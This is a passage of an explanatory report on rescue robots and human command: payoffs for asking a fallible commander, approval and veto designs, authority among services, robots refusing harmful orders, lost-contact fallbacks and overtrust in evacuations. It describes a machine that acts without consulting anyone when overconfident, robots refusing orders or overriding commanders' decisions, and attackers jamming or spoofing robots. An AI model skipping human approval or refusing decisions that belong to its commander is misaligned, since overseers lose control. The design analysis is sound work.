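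Asking the fallible commander is therefore better than acting alone by 3.4, and is worthwhile unless the harm from the delay outweighs that gain. The robot can wait if the survivor is stable, but perhaps not if water is rising in the void.

Fatigue reduces the advantage of asking over acting alone. With an error rate of 40%, asking is worth only 1.8 before accounting for delay, so acting alone is better if the delay reduces that value by more than 0.8. At an error rate of about 46%, asking is no better than acting alone, even if the answer comes instantly.

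Now suppose the true chance of success is 60%. Acting alone is then worth −2 and asking is worth 3.2, so a machine with an accurate estimate would ask. But if its software estimates the chance at 90%, it will value acting at 7 and asking at 6.8, and it will act without asking.

| | True chance 70% | True chance 60% | What a machine calculates if it assumes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 1 | −2 | 7 |
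| Ask a commander who errs 20% of the time | 4.4 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

If a machine decides for itself when to ask, overestimating an action's chance of success can lead it both to take a dangerous action and to consult no one first. With these payoffs, the machine stops asking once its estimate passes 89%, so an agency should check how often moves that the software rated at 90% went well. Until someone has checked, the machine should ask before doing anything that could bring down rubble, whatever its estimate.

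A robot can also be too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with exaggerated uncertainty produces less value, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. A robot that asks before moving each brick will also wear out the person whose judgement it needs.

The example treats all errors as equally likely, whereas in the original game people err less when more is at stake. This difference needn't change the result much. Asking would also be worth 4.4 if the commander wrongly stopped 27% of the good moves but wrongly allowed only 12% of the bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions unrealistic and extends the analysis to any pattern of human error.

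A more serious limitation of the game is that the person is the robot's only source of information. A real robot could look at the debris from another angle, and often it should do that before asking the commander, so that it can ask a better question.

### Four ways to share the decision

A commander can approve each step, authorise a whole class of actions in advance, or let the machine announce a step and go ahead unless someone vetoes it in time. The commander can also state the mission's purpose and limits and leave the rest to the machine, an approach called acting on commander's intent.

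| Design | If the commander is silent | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | The machine waits | Rare actions that nobody can undo, such as moving a beam | Delay and overload |
| Veto within a time limit | It goes ahead | Small, reversible steps | Nobody saw the message |
| Authorise a class in advance | It goes ahead within the class | Frequent, well-tested actions, such as photographing roofs | A case that only seems to belong to the class |
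| Commander's intent | It chooses its own way within the limits | Fast-changing conditions | It misreads the intent |

Approval and veto differ only when nobody replies. Suppose the commander from the debris example answers half of all requests in time. At a 70% chance of success, approval is worth half of 4.4, or 2.2. A veto is worth 2.7, because the machine also acts when it gets no answer and gains an average of 1 each time it does. At 60%, approval is worth 1.6 and a veto 0.6. With these values, a veto is better only if the chance of success is above two-thirds, and an overconfident machine will too often estimate that it is. Commanders are also most likely to miss a message when the site is most dangerous. For both reasons, a veto is a poor design for anything that could kill someone.

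Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) compared three similar designs in a simulated pandemic, where participants played a physician deciding who got scarce hospital beds. In the first design, the software advised them. In the second, it took over the patients they assigned to it. In the third, it sorted all the patients by itself, following instructions they had given earlier. Participants felt more engaged, had more control and kept closer to ethical guidelines in the first two designs. The third put less moral strain on them. That would be a relief to a physician 20 hours into a shift, but it may also mean that participants thought less about the patients.

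As a compromise, the machine could handle routine choices and pass those that affect people's welfare or rights to a human operator. Verhagen and colleagues proposed this for firefighting robots in their 2024 paper, but acknowledged that it depends on the robot recognising such choices. When it fails to, an overloaded operator may not notice that it has made a moral decision.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman then tested the idea with 72 people in simulated office fires (*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, 2025). One decision was whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured victim. Participants placed more moral trust in the software that left more decisions to them, and agreed with it more. They also took decisions back more often when the software described the possible consequences. A machine asking a commander for a decision should therefore explain what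 could go wrong. However, the participants were mostly young graduates with one short task, and commanders handling many problems at once may be less keen to make every decision.

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* found that experts felt in control when they could see the consequences of decisions quickly, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. At a collapse, a decision to skip a building may look harmless for days. The experts made little use of explanations during the task, possibly because they were short of time, although they called them useful afterwards. During a rescue, people will probably read no more than one line about the main danger.

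In *Don't blame me* (2026), the number of actions offered to a human overseer affected how accurate the decisions were, how long they took, and how responsible participants considered the overseer to be. The number of options on a robot's request screen may therefore matter, so an agency should test the screen along with the robot.

### From meaningful human control to meaningful human command

The idea of meaningful human control came from the debate over autonomous weapons and has since been applied to rescue robots. Philosophers usually set two conditions for it. The machine must respond to people's moral reasons, and at least one person who designs or works with it must understand what it can do and what its actions mean morally. Engineers often take this to require a supervisor with enough information and time to step in.

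Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that constant supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine. They want a commander to state the purpose, the limits and the desired end, and the machine to work out how to achieve it. Their model is mission command, an approach NATO has adopted that goes back to the Prussian army. Under it, soldiers may depart from the plan when conditions change, as long as they serve the commander's intent.

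In one fictional example, a driverless vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander tells it to favour concealment over speed and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision afterwards.

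The story shows what the idea means but gives no evidence that it works, since the authors decided how it ended. It also shows a danger. The vehicle relaxed its reporting limit because it could not reach anyone, which is when a limit matters most. At a collapse, the commander should separate preferences, which the machine may trade against each other, from hard limits, which it may not. An order might tell a robot to find living people in the east stairwell before dark and let it choose the route, but forbid it to go within 40 feet of the standing tower or move anything. (What it should do once the link has gone is a separate problem.)

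The military argument also applies only partly to disaster response. Hepworth and colleagues say that military robots differ from others because armies intend to harm, face an enemy who tries to disrupt them, and gain by deciding faster than that enemy. An earthquake involves no such enemy. There may be one after an attack, but most of the rescue work is still careful searching, which leaves time for a 30-second question. The better civilian argument for commander's intent is that one supervisor may have ten machines to oversee.

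In the fictional mission, the vehicle repeats the mission, the route and the main limits back to the commander before it leaves, a step worth copying directly. A robot that uses a language model to interpret orders needs such a step because the model may misread them. Other researchers want machines to infer intent from what an operator does. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for studying this in search and rescue. A guess about intent could help a robot choose which picture to show first, but it shouldn't count as permission.

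### When fire, police and medics disagree

Commander's intent assumes that there is one commander. In theory, the American rule of one supervisor per responder settles most cases, since the robot works for whoever it has been assigned to. But after a bombing, police and firefighters may disagree about whether to move the rubble. A medic may want the robot to stay with a patient whom the commander considers stable.

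IJtsma and Hargis separate three things that people easily confuse in such disputes: being able to do a task, having permission to do it, and answering for the result. The manufacturer's engineer may know best how much the arm can lift, but has no authority to send the robot into a void. A sensible division would be:

| Who | Decides | Does not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander, or the supervisor they name | Where the machine goes and what it does | Whether to exceed its tested limits |
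| Police | What counts as evidence, and where an armed threat closes an area | Whether to pull it off a rescue without the commander's agreement |
| Medic | How it handles a patient | Whether it enters a closed zone |
| Owner | Whether to lend it, and how much damage is acceptable | Its tasks once it has started |
| Manufacturer | The loads and temperatures it can stand | Its tasks, or changes to its software during the incident |

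The owner's position on damage to the robot should be settled before the robot is deployed. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) ask who has the right to damage a machine when an order would wreck it. The valve mission in Germany ruined the robot's seals and tracks, and nobody would have wanted to negotiate over that damage 200 metres from a reactor full of explosive gas.

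If two authorised people still give conflicting orders, the robot should tell both about the conflict, refer it to their shared supervisor, and meanwhile continue any work neither has objected to. It should not choose between the services itself. Under a unified command there may be no shared supervisor, so the services should agree beforehand on a default, which should be rescue when someone may be alive in the rubble.

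The machine also needs a way to check who is giving the order. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that anyone who overrides a refusal must prove their authorisation and accept liability. A version for ordinary orders could work like this:

1. The command post gives each supervisor a digital key when they sign in. The key is valid for one role and one shift.
2. The machine accepts a task only if the key is valid and the task falls within that role.
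3. At a handover, the outgoing and incoming supervisors both confirm, and the old key stops working.
4. The machine displays whom it is working for and copies its orders to the other services.

The third step would have helped at Surfside, where accounts disagree about when the police took over. The fourth addresses the failure to share information at Manchester Arena.

Keys can fail in a disaster. Networks go down, and at the World Trade Center the man the robot crews expected to work under died in the collapse. The system therefore has to work offline and name deputies. A key also proves only who sent an order, and the sender may not have the latest information.

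People without a key will still shout orders at the robot. If a passing firefighter tells it to stop, it should normally stop first and check afterwards, because an unnecessary stop usually delays work by minutes, while an unauthorised start could kill someone. The robot should pass any other request from people without a key to its supervisor as information.

### Refusing a harmful order

Guide dogs offer a model for refusing orders. Trainers teach them to refuse a command to go forward if they see a speeding car or a sudden drop, which *See Spot Guide* (2024) calls intelligent disobedience. The dog has information that the handler lacks. A robot deep in rubble may likewise detect gas or a drop that nobody outside knows about.

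The dog's disobedience is also very limited, since it stops but doesn't pick a new destination. A robot can do slightly more. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) sets out a sequence in which the robot keeps a few permanent goals, such as the handler's safety, works out what the handler wants and how they expect to get it, checks for a conflict, and tries to resolve any it finds. In the last step, a rescue robot might report that someone may be under the slab and suggest lifting it from the other end.

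Slavkovik and colleagues would have a machine check whether an order is feasible, then safe, then acceptable under law and ethics, then efficient. It must give reasons for every refusal. Whether the user can override it depends on the reason:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The machine cannot do it | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
| It endangers other people or the surroundings | No |
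| It endangers the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The machine has something more important to do | In an emergency |

Two of these answers look wrong for a disaster. The ban on overriding a refusal when others are in danger makes sense at a pedestrian crossing, where the dog and handler can wait. In a collapsed building, lifting a slab may endanger one trapped person and leaving it may kill another. If the machine refuses to lift the slab and nobody can override it, the machine has in effect chosen between them. A better rule would have the machine stop until a second person, such as the safety officer, confirms the order.

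The permission to override ethical refusals is too broad. The argument for it is that machines are tools, so a person who understands the violation and accepts liability should be able to insist. But a medic's acceptance of liability doesn't help a patient whom the machine has moved down the list because of their nationality. If a public authority has ruled out certain grounds for a decision in advance, no one should be able to make the machine act on them.

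A machine can be right to refuse an order even when it is probably mistaken about the danger. The most common objection to refusal is that such mistakes will be frequent. In the search example, the detector had only about a 15% chance of being right when it reported a person in an unlikely place. Suppose lifting a slab is worth +10 if nobody is underneath and −200 if someone is. With a 15% chance of a person there, the lift is worth about −22 on average, so the robot should stop. With these values, it should stop whenever the chance is above about 5%.

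But about 85% of those refusals would be false alarms, and a commander who has overridden ten of them will probably override the eleventh without looking. Refusals should therefore be easy to check. The robot should send the picture and wait for a second look with a different sensor. It should refuse outright only for hazards it can measure directly.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) supports keeping refusal narrow. Even robots under remote control may need to question a command that would lead to an unsafe outcome, but the paper describes disobedience as riskier at higher levels of autonomy, where rules are less clear and feedback comes late. A robot that stops at the edge of a drop while its driver pushes the joystick forward is doing roughly what a guide dog does. If it refuses to leave a building because its software still classes the mission as rescue after the change to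 recovery, it is overriding a decision that belongs to the commander.

An attacker could also exploit a robot's ability to refuse orders. A fake hazard could stop the robot as effectively as a stolen key could misdirect it, which is another reason to let a second person confirm an order after a refusal.

Hazards in rubble also change as gas clears and slabs shift, so a refusal that was right at first may be keeping a crew from a survivor ten minutes later. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models a guide dog and its handler as players in a formal game and finds that the dog can keep both from harm and still reach the goal whenever a safe path exists, but it assumes that hazards stay in place. At a collapse, the robot should take a new reading every few minutes and tell its supervisor as soon as the reason for refusing has gone.

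## What should a machine do when it loses contact or becomes a danger itself?

A machine that loses contact should switch to a behaviour its crew chose before it set off. A small drone inside a building should usually land, a ground robot in a tunnel should usually retrace its path until the signal returns, and a driverless car should get out of the traffic lane. The crew also has to plan for the harm a machine can do, because a robot that stops in the wrong place may block the only way to a survivor.

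### Why links fail

Radio works best with a clear line of sight, which is rare underground. *NeBula* (2021), which describes one team's robots in a DARPA underground exploration contest, lists limited line of sight, the behaviour of radio waves in passages, and varying geology among the causes of poor radio contact. Concrete and steel can also block or weaken signals in a collapsed building, so a robot can lose contact by turning one corner.

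In a damaged city, a machine may still work when the communications network fails. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The fault can also be at the operator's end. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) reports that a brief power cut during a contest run cut off the operator's contact with most of the robots and half of the display. The robots and their radios were unaffected because they ran on batteries.

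Sometimes the link works but nobody answers because the person at the other end has 30 other messages to read. A robot that needs a reply is then as stuck as one with no signal, so a crew should plan for unanswered messages as well as lost contact.

### Stop, go back or carry on?

| Response | Usually right | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | People are close and the machine is stable | It blocks a passage, or water is rising |
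| Hover | A drone outdoors has lost its signal for a few seconds | The battery runs down, or a helicopter is coming |
| Fly straight back | The sky is clear and the route is safe | The drone is indoors |
| Retrace the path to the last signal | A ground robot has just crossed that ground safely | The way back has closed |
| Finish the task | The robot is only looking, and has a time limit | It would move or touch anything |
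| Drop a relay | The signal is fading and the robot has further to go | The relay would lie near a possible bomb |

A relay is a small radio that the robot leaves on the ground to pass messages along. The robot has to drop it while still receiving a signal, since a relay out of range of the base is no help.

A robot that finishes its task after losing contact relies on authority the commander gave in advance, and its orders can go out of date. A robot out of contact at Surfside would not have known that engineers had widened the closed area, and might have walked back through it. A time limit on working without contact restricts how old its orders can become.

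Keeping trips out of contact short limits how much information the crew can lose. Suppose a robot makes one useful find for every minute it explores, and each minute out of contact carries a 2% chance that it falls or gets stuck for good. If it explores for ten minutes and takes ten more to come back, it returns 67% of the time and delivers an average of 6.7 finds. If it instead makes two trips of five minutes out and five back, each into new ground, it delivers an average of 7.4, and the first batch arrives ten minutes sooner. But these short trips can't reach someone eight minutes in. A crew could start with short trips and allow a longer one if those find nothing.

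### How robots worked without contact in 2021

Teams in the Subterranean Challenge, a three-year DARPA contest, had to make these choices. At the final in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including mannequins, phones and gas-filled rooms. Only one person per team could direct the robots.

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes how the winning team's four-legged robots handled lost contact. By default, each robot kept checking its connection to the base. After several failed checks in a row, it retraced its path until the connection came back. The supervisor could instead give a robot a set amount of time to explore out of range. The robot stored its finds, turned back when the time ran out, and sent the finds once it reconnected.

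In the final, the budgets ranged from 5 to 13 minutes, and a trip could last twice as long because the robot also had to return. CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, an Australian team, each found 23 objects, but CERBERUS won the tie because it had reported its last find earlier. Tranzatto and colleagues think short, frequent trips worked better than long ones would have, though they didn't test long trips in the final.

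The two practice runs allow a rough comparison. On the first day, the team let one robot go beyond radio range and scored 7 points. On the second, it kept every robot in range, explored less, and scored 6. The one-point difference means little because DARPA had rearranged the course overnight and the team had changed some of its software. The smaller area explored is better evidence, and Tranzatto and colleagues attribute it to the need to stay connected.

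CSIRO Data61 had come to a similar view earlier in the contest. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) reports that an unreliable radio network held the team back in the first round. The team then put more effort into autonomy than into better radios, and its most successful robots worked out of range for long periods. Robinson and colleagues describe a separate task the team's robots had for sharing data, in which a robot headed towards the base until it had uploaded all its data and downloaded any it was missing.

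A robot from Team CoSTAR lost contact ten minutes into a practice run and fell 80 seconds later with 22 reports still unsent, according to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025). If one of those reports had been about a survivor, the crew would not have known. A rescue robot that finds a living person should therefore go back and report at once, even if it has time left.

A robot can also fail to get back the way it came. DARPA's final course had moving obstacles, including an opening that closed after a robot had gone through. One of these obstacles blocked a CERBERUS robot as it tried to retrace its path, and it stayed stuck for the rest of the run. Rubble can also close behind a robot, so the robot needs another fallback, such as looking for a different route or parking where a crew can reach it.

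Relays helped less than the team had planned. Two of its robots carried four each, but the supervisor dropped only three of the eight. The robots were reliable enough out of range to need fewer, and the supervisor was too busy to decide where to put the rest. At one point a robot with an oversensitive gas detector sent 30 reports in five minutes, and the supervisor scored nothing for 18 minutes around the time of the resulting backlog. Tranzatto and colleagues concluded that robots should drop relays automatically. Team Explorer's robots already did this, based on distance, line of sight and signal strength, and the team came fourth with 17 points. Robots also have to carry relays without damaging them. One team's robot snapped all of its relays off on a tight turn because its software had not allowed for their size.

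### Why the computer has to be on board

A robot that sends its pictures to a data centre and waits for instructions needs the radio link, the local network, the power supply and the data centre to work at the same time. If each worked 95% of the time independently, all four would work at once 81% of the time. A disaster makes this worse because it can cause several failures together. An earthquake can knock out the power, the phone masts and the cables within a minute.

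It also stops every machine that shares the service at the same time. In Wuhan, China, more than 100 driverless taxis stopped one evening in 2026 because of what police called a system malfunction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated road. The police did not explain the malfunction, so the cause may not have been a lost connection, though a failure in any shared system would have much the same effect.

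A robot can use a large remote model when one is available, perhaps to interpret a complicated order, but it should not need one to avoid people, stay inside its limits and get back. The Triage Challenge's ban on internet and cloud access during runs is therefore worth copying in acceptance tests.

### The 2026 Triage Challenge rules as a specification

The contest put moving machines among hundreds of volunteers, so DARPA needed detailed safety rules. They require three levels of emergency stop:

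| Level | Who uses it | Which machines | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Team's wireless stop | The crew | All | Ground robots stop and are in a safe state within 30 seconds; drones hover or fly back |
| 2. Recovery wireless stop | DARPA's staff | Ground robots (optional for drones) | The robot pauses with its power on |
| 3. Red button on the machine | Whoever is next to it | Any machine over 10 kg | It is motionless within 5 seconds |

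With the first level, the crew must also be able to stop every machine in radio range within 60 seconds. The rules set no time limit for the second level and refer teams to a separate guide.

Stopping is sensibly made easier than restarting. A safety officer can trigger the team's stop, but only the team's supervisor can authorise the reset. The red button locks when someone presses it and stays locked until someone twists it.

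The time limits are too long to protect a casualty by themselves. Ground robots may travel at up to 5 metres a second, so one that kept moving until the 30-second deadline would cover 150 metres. Wireless stops also can't reach a robot that has lost contact. The machine needs its own sensors and limits to keep it away from people.

DARPA sets those limits by size:

| Machine | Minimum distance from a casualty |
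|---|---|
| Ground robot | 2 m |
| Drone under 175 g | 1 m |
| Drone of 175–300 g | 2 m |
| Drone of 300 g to 5 kg | 6 m |
| Drone over 5 kg | 10 m |

Drones of any size may not hover directly above anyone. If a machine comes too close, the crew must stop it, and an official decides whether it can safely continue. If it hits a casualty, the run ends. These distances suit machines that only observe. A robot that delivers water or drags someone clear has to come closer, so it would need separate rules on speed and force.

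Each machine must also report its position at least once a second and stay inside a geofence, a boundary stored in its software that includes a ceiling for drones. In 2021, a CERBERUS drone flew up into the space above the starting area instead of entering the course. Its software had no way to mark that space as forbidden, and a pilot had to land the drone by hand. DARPA's boundary relies on satellite positioning, which would not work deep in rubble. There, a robot would have to measure its limits against its own map, with a margin for drift.

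According to the rules, a drone's standard response to lost contact is to fly back to its launch point, but this is hazardous indoors, where the drone is likely to crash. Teams that send small drones into buildings should set them to land where they are instead, and a drone that has landed on the course can't take off again during that run. Landing in place is sensible, although a drone that lands in a doorway could trip a medic.

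The section on lost contact covers only drones. A rescue service could adapt the CERBERUS method for ground robots. The robot would wait a few seconds, then retrace its path to the last signal. If the way was blocked, it would move to the side and save power for a light and a radio beacon. The service should allow tethers, although DARPA banned them from the contest, citing the complexity of the courses. A cable can carry a stop command through concrete, and a crew can sometimes use it to pull out a robot that has broken down.

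### Why a stop must not switch off a legged robot

If someone cuts the power to a wheeled robot on level ground, it usually stays where it is, but a robot that needs its motors to stand will collapse, possibly onto the casualty it was examining or the medic who pressed the button. On stairs it could also slide into people below. DARPA's rules therefore define the second-level stop as a pause, and under them robots that need power to stand should not fall when staff use it.

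This matters most for the red button, because the person pressing it is within the robot's reach, but the rules do not repeat it there. A better design would have the robot freeze, check the ground beneath it, and lower itself slowly if nobody is there. It should sit down while it still has the power to do so safely, because it will fall when the battery runs out.

A legged robot can also lose power on its own. On the first practice day in 2021, a CERBERUS robot caught a foot in a railway track and shut down when its motors drew too much current as it tried to pull free. The minimum distance from casualties has to allow for a sudden fall, including on a slope.

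### How a machine can endanger people on the site

The Triage Challenge allows ground robots of up to 200 kg, more than most pairs of rescuers weigh. Such a robot could shift a slab that is holding up others, and retracing its path would put its weight on the same slab again. Engineers should therefore approve a robot's weight before it goes onto the rubble. The contest rules forbid machines to dig or to damage the course on purpose, and a robot that loses contact at a collapsed building should likewise never push, pull or dig.

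Leaking gas is common after a collapse, and an ordinary robot's motors, switches or damaged battery could ignite it. A drone in an earlier round of the Subterranean Challenge crashed and caught fire. DARPA banned combustible fuels from the Triage Challenge, but batteries can burn too. Only machines built for explosive atmospheres should enter a space that may contain gas. The crew has to decide whether a robot can enter before sending it in, because an ordinary robot already in gas could make a spark whether it drives on, backs out or switches off.

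A broken robot can also block a void less than a metre wide, shutting out the search camera, the next robot and the rescuer. The contest does a little to discourage teams from leaving disabled machines on the course by counting them towards the team's limit until they are removed. Before each entry, a commander should ask whether people could still get past if the robot broke down at the narrowest point. If not, the robot needs a cable or rope strong enough to drag it out. The robot lost at the World Trade Center did not have one.

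Drones can stop a helicopter from landing. DARPA's height limit of 30 metres would help keep the two apart, but many drones climb to a preset height before flying home, so one that loses contact could climb into a helicopter's path. The crew should set the preset height below that limit and choose a landing place away from the helicopters' approach. The commander should ground the drones before a helicopter arrives. A drone that has already lost contact won't receive the order, so it should hover only briefly before landing.

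After an attack, someone may be interfering with the machines on purpose. A robot cannot distinguish a jammed signal from one blocked by concrete. If it always returns to its starting point when it loses contact, an attacker could use jamming to clear robots from an area or follow a drone back to its crew. The crew could send machines back to an empty meeting point instead. DARPA requires encrypted links, which make it harder to read the data or send false commands but do not prevent jamming. A false satellite signal could also give a robot the wrong position relative to its geofence, so the robot should compare its satellite position with its own map and stop if they disagree.

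Movement or a radio signal could also set off a second bomb, so a robot that sees a suspicious object should stay away and not drop a relay there. A relay is a small unattended box with a battery and an aerial, so a police officer might well mistake it for a bomb. CERBERUS marked each relay on the supervisor's map. At an attack site, the police should have that map too, and each relay should carry a clear label.

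### Driverless cars in the San Francisco power cut

Machines not involved in a rescue can get in its way. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on.

Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dead lights in one day, but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe. So many cars asked at once that replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo does not say how many cars got stuck, so we can't calculate how often they failed.

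A small imbalance is enough to cause such a backlog. Suppose 30 requests come in each minute and ten people each take 30 seconds to answer one, so together they answer 20 a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait ten minutes. The cars may also block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that this happened with some robotaxis, and that remote staff may struggle to untangle them if the system treats each car separately.

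At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). The company paused its service at 6 p.m. and told the cars to park or return to base. The mayor seems not to have heard right away, since he was still asking at about 8:24 p.m. whether the cars were off the roads. A city should not have to rely on texts between its mayor and a company's chief executive to get cars out of the way and confirm that they are gone.

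Waymo then began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. This should shorten the queue of requests, but the cars must then judge more crossings correctly on their own, and Waymo's account includes no test results on whether they do. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for first responders.

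Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Both comments appear in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

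California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. They partly carry out an existing state law, so the power cut was not their only cause. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the main duties:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- First responders must have access to a way of overriding the car and moving it manually.
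- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message.

According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, the emergency provisions took effect on July 1. Three days later, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked the state for tougher standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that cars in the city had stalled, run out of battery and needed towing.

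The electronic closures can fail in a disaster because a car without a phone signal won't receive the message, and one stuck in traffic can't obey it. A car that loses contact should therefore pull over by default, clear of junctions and fire station exits, while it can still move. The manual override is the backup for cars that can't pull over.

Companies can also take cars off the road before a forecast storm. Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service on November 23, 2026, ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). In May it had paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Earthquakes don't give companies enough warning to clear the roads, so regulators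 should test how the cars behave when traffic lights, the phone network and remote staff are all unavailable at once.

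## How far can rescuers and survivors rely on what the machine tells them?

People should rely on a machine's report only as far as its record in similar conditions supports, but few people at a disaster know that record. They can overtrust the machine, relying on it more than its performance warrants, as when someone follows a faulty robot away from a good exit. They can also undertrust it, relying on it too little, as when a crew ignores a detector that has found a survivor. Someone whose trust matches the machine's performance is well calibrated.

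Many people stay where they are when a fire alarm sounds because they assume it is false. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports that some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. In the best-known experiment with robots, by contrast, people trusted the robot too much.

### Following a robot that had already gone wrong

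For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire with artificial smoke and alarms. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure. The 42 volunteers, mostly college students, did not know there would be an emergency. A hidden researcher steered a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which each volunteer followed to a meeting room. There, the volunteers shut the door, read an article and completed a survey while the researchers filled the corridor with smoke.

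When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had entered through.

The main comparison involved 26 people, according to Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. The robot had led 13 of them efficiently and taken the other 13 on a roundabout route, going into the wrong room and circling twice. All 26 followed it in the emergency.

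The researchers then tested 16 more people with robots that performed worse. Some volunteers saw the robot stop on the way to the meeting room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. The five who did not follow must all have been among the last 16. In the harshest version, the robot directed six people to a dark room blocked by furniture. Two squeezed past it, according to Gizmodo Australia.

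Most participants said afterwards that they followed the robot because it seemed to know more than they did, or because nobody would have programmed it to mislead people. Few had noticed the exit sign, because they were watching the robot. The researchers suggest that it had become an authority figure.

Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable, since there was smoke in the corridor and a robot built for emergencies might well have known a safer way out. The volunteers also rated the emergency as not very realistic, so some may have been cooperating with the experiment. *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often use compliance as a measure of trust, but people can comply for other reasons. The two people who climbed towards a dark room are better evidence of overtrust, though they are a very small sample.

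The experiment also can't rule out that a robot's earlier mistakes make people less willing to follow it. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had lost its way, all 13 people in a group would follow it about one time in 18.

### What later experiments add

A robot can gain trust without doing its job any better. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students took turns with a robot dog to search for cubes that helped them decode a message. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which either found useful cubes or made frequent errors. The dog also either followed the student around and did a "happy dance" when they succeeded, or kept its distance. Errors greatly reduced trust in the distant dog, but students trusted the attentive, error-prone dog about as much as a competent one.

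The students reported their trust as part of a game, and they risked nothing by being wrong. Even so, a rescue robot does not need to perform a happy dance. If friendly behaviour helps to calm survivors, the robot's makers should test whether it also makes survivors follow bad directions.

Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, asked 28 people to guard computer servers in two buildings with the help of patrol robots that sent alerts about intruders. Half did this on a real campus and half in an on-screen copy. The two groups differed significantly in workload. They also had different reasons for trusting the robots, whose physical presence mattered in one setting and whose reliable alerts mattered in the other. Simulations may therefore be poor at predicting what people will do in a real building.

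That matters because simulated evacuations have given quite different results from the staged fire. Wagner's 2021 article reports a virtual experiment in which a robot either led people all the way to an exit or pointed them to the next robot along the route. These are the shares who followed:

| What the person had seen | Robot led all the way | Robots passed the person along |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
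| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

The leading robot lost 15 points because of an earlier mistake and 30 because of a crowd going the other way. The 2016 volunteers had no crowd to follow, so their result may not apply to a full office building.

A later physical test with no crowd came closer to the 2016 result. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off smoke alarms while people were reading in an office. Twelve of 14 followed a robot to an exit that was farther away and unfamiliar. The robot had not made deliberate mistakes beforehand, so the test shows that people were willing to follow it, not that they overtrusted it.

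People may also overtrust a robot when they are under no time pressure. In a game described in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, a humanoid robot pointed to a hidden brick. About 30% of first moves went to that brick, even though players could see a different brick with the highest possible value. These players may have been trying to be kind to the robot, which is another reason to be careful about treating compliance as trust.

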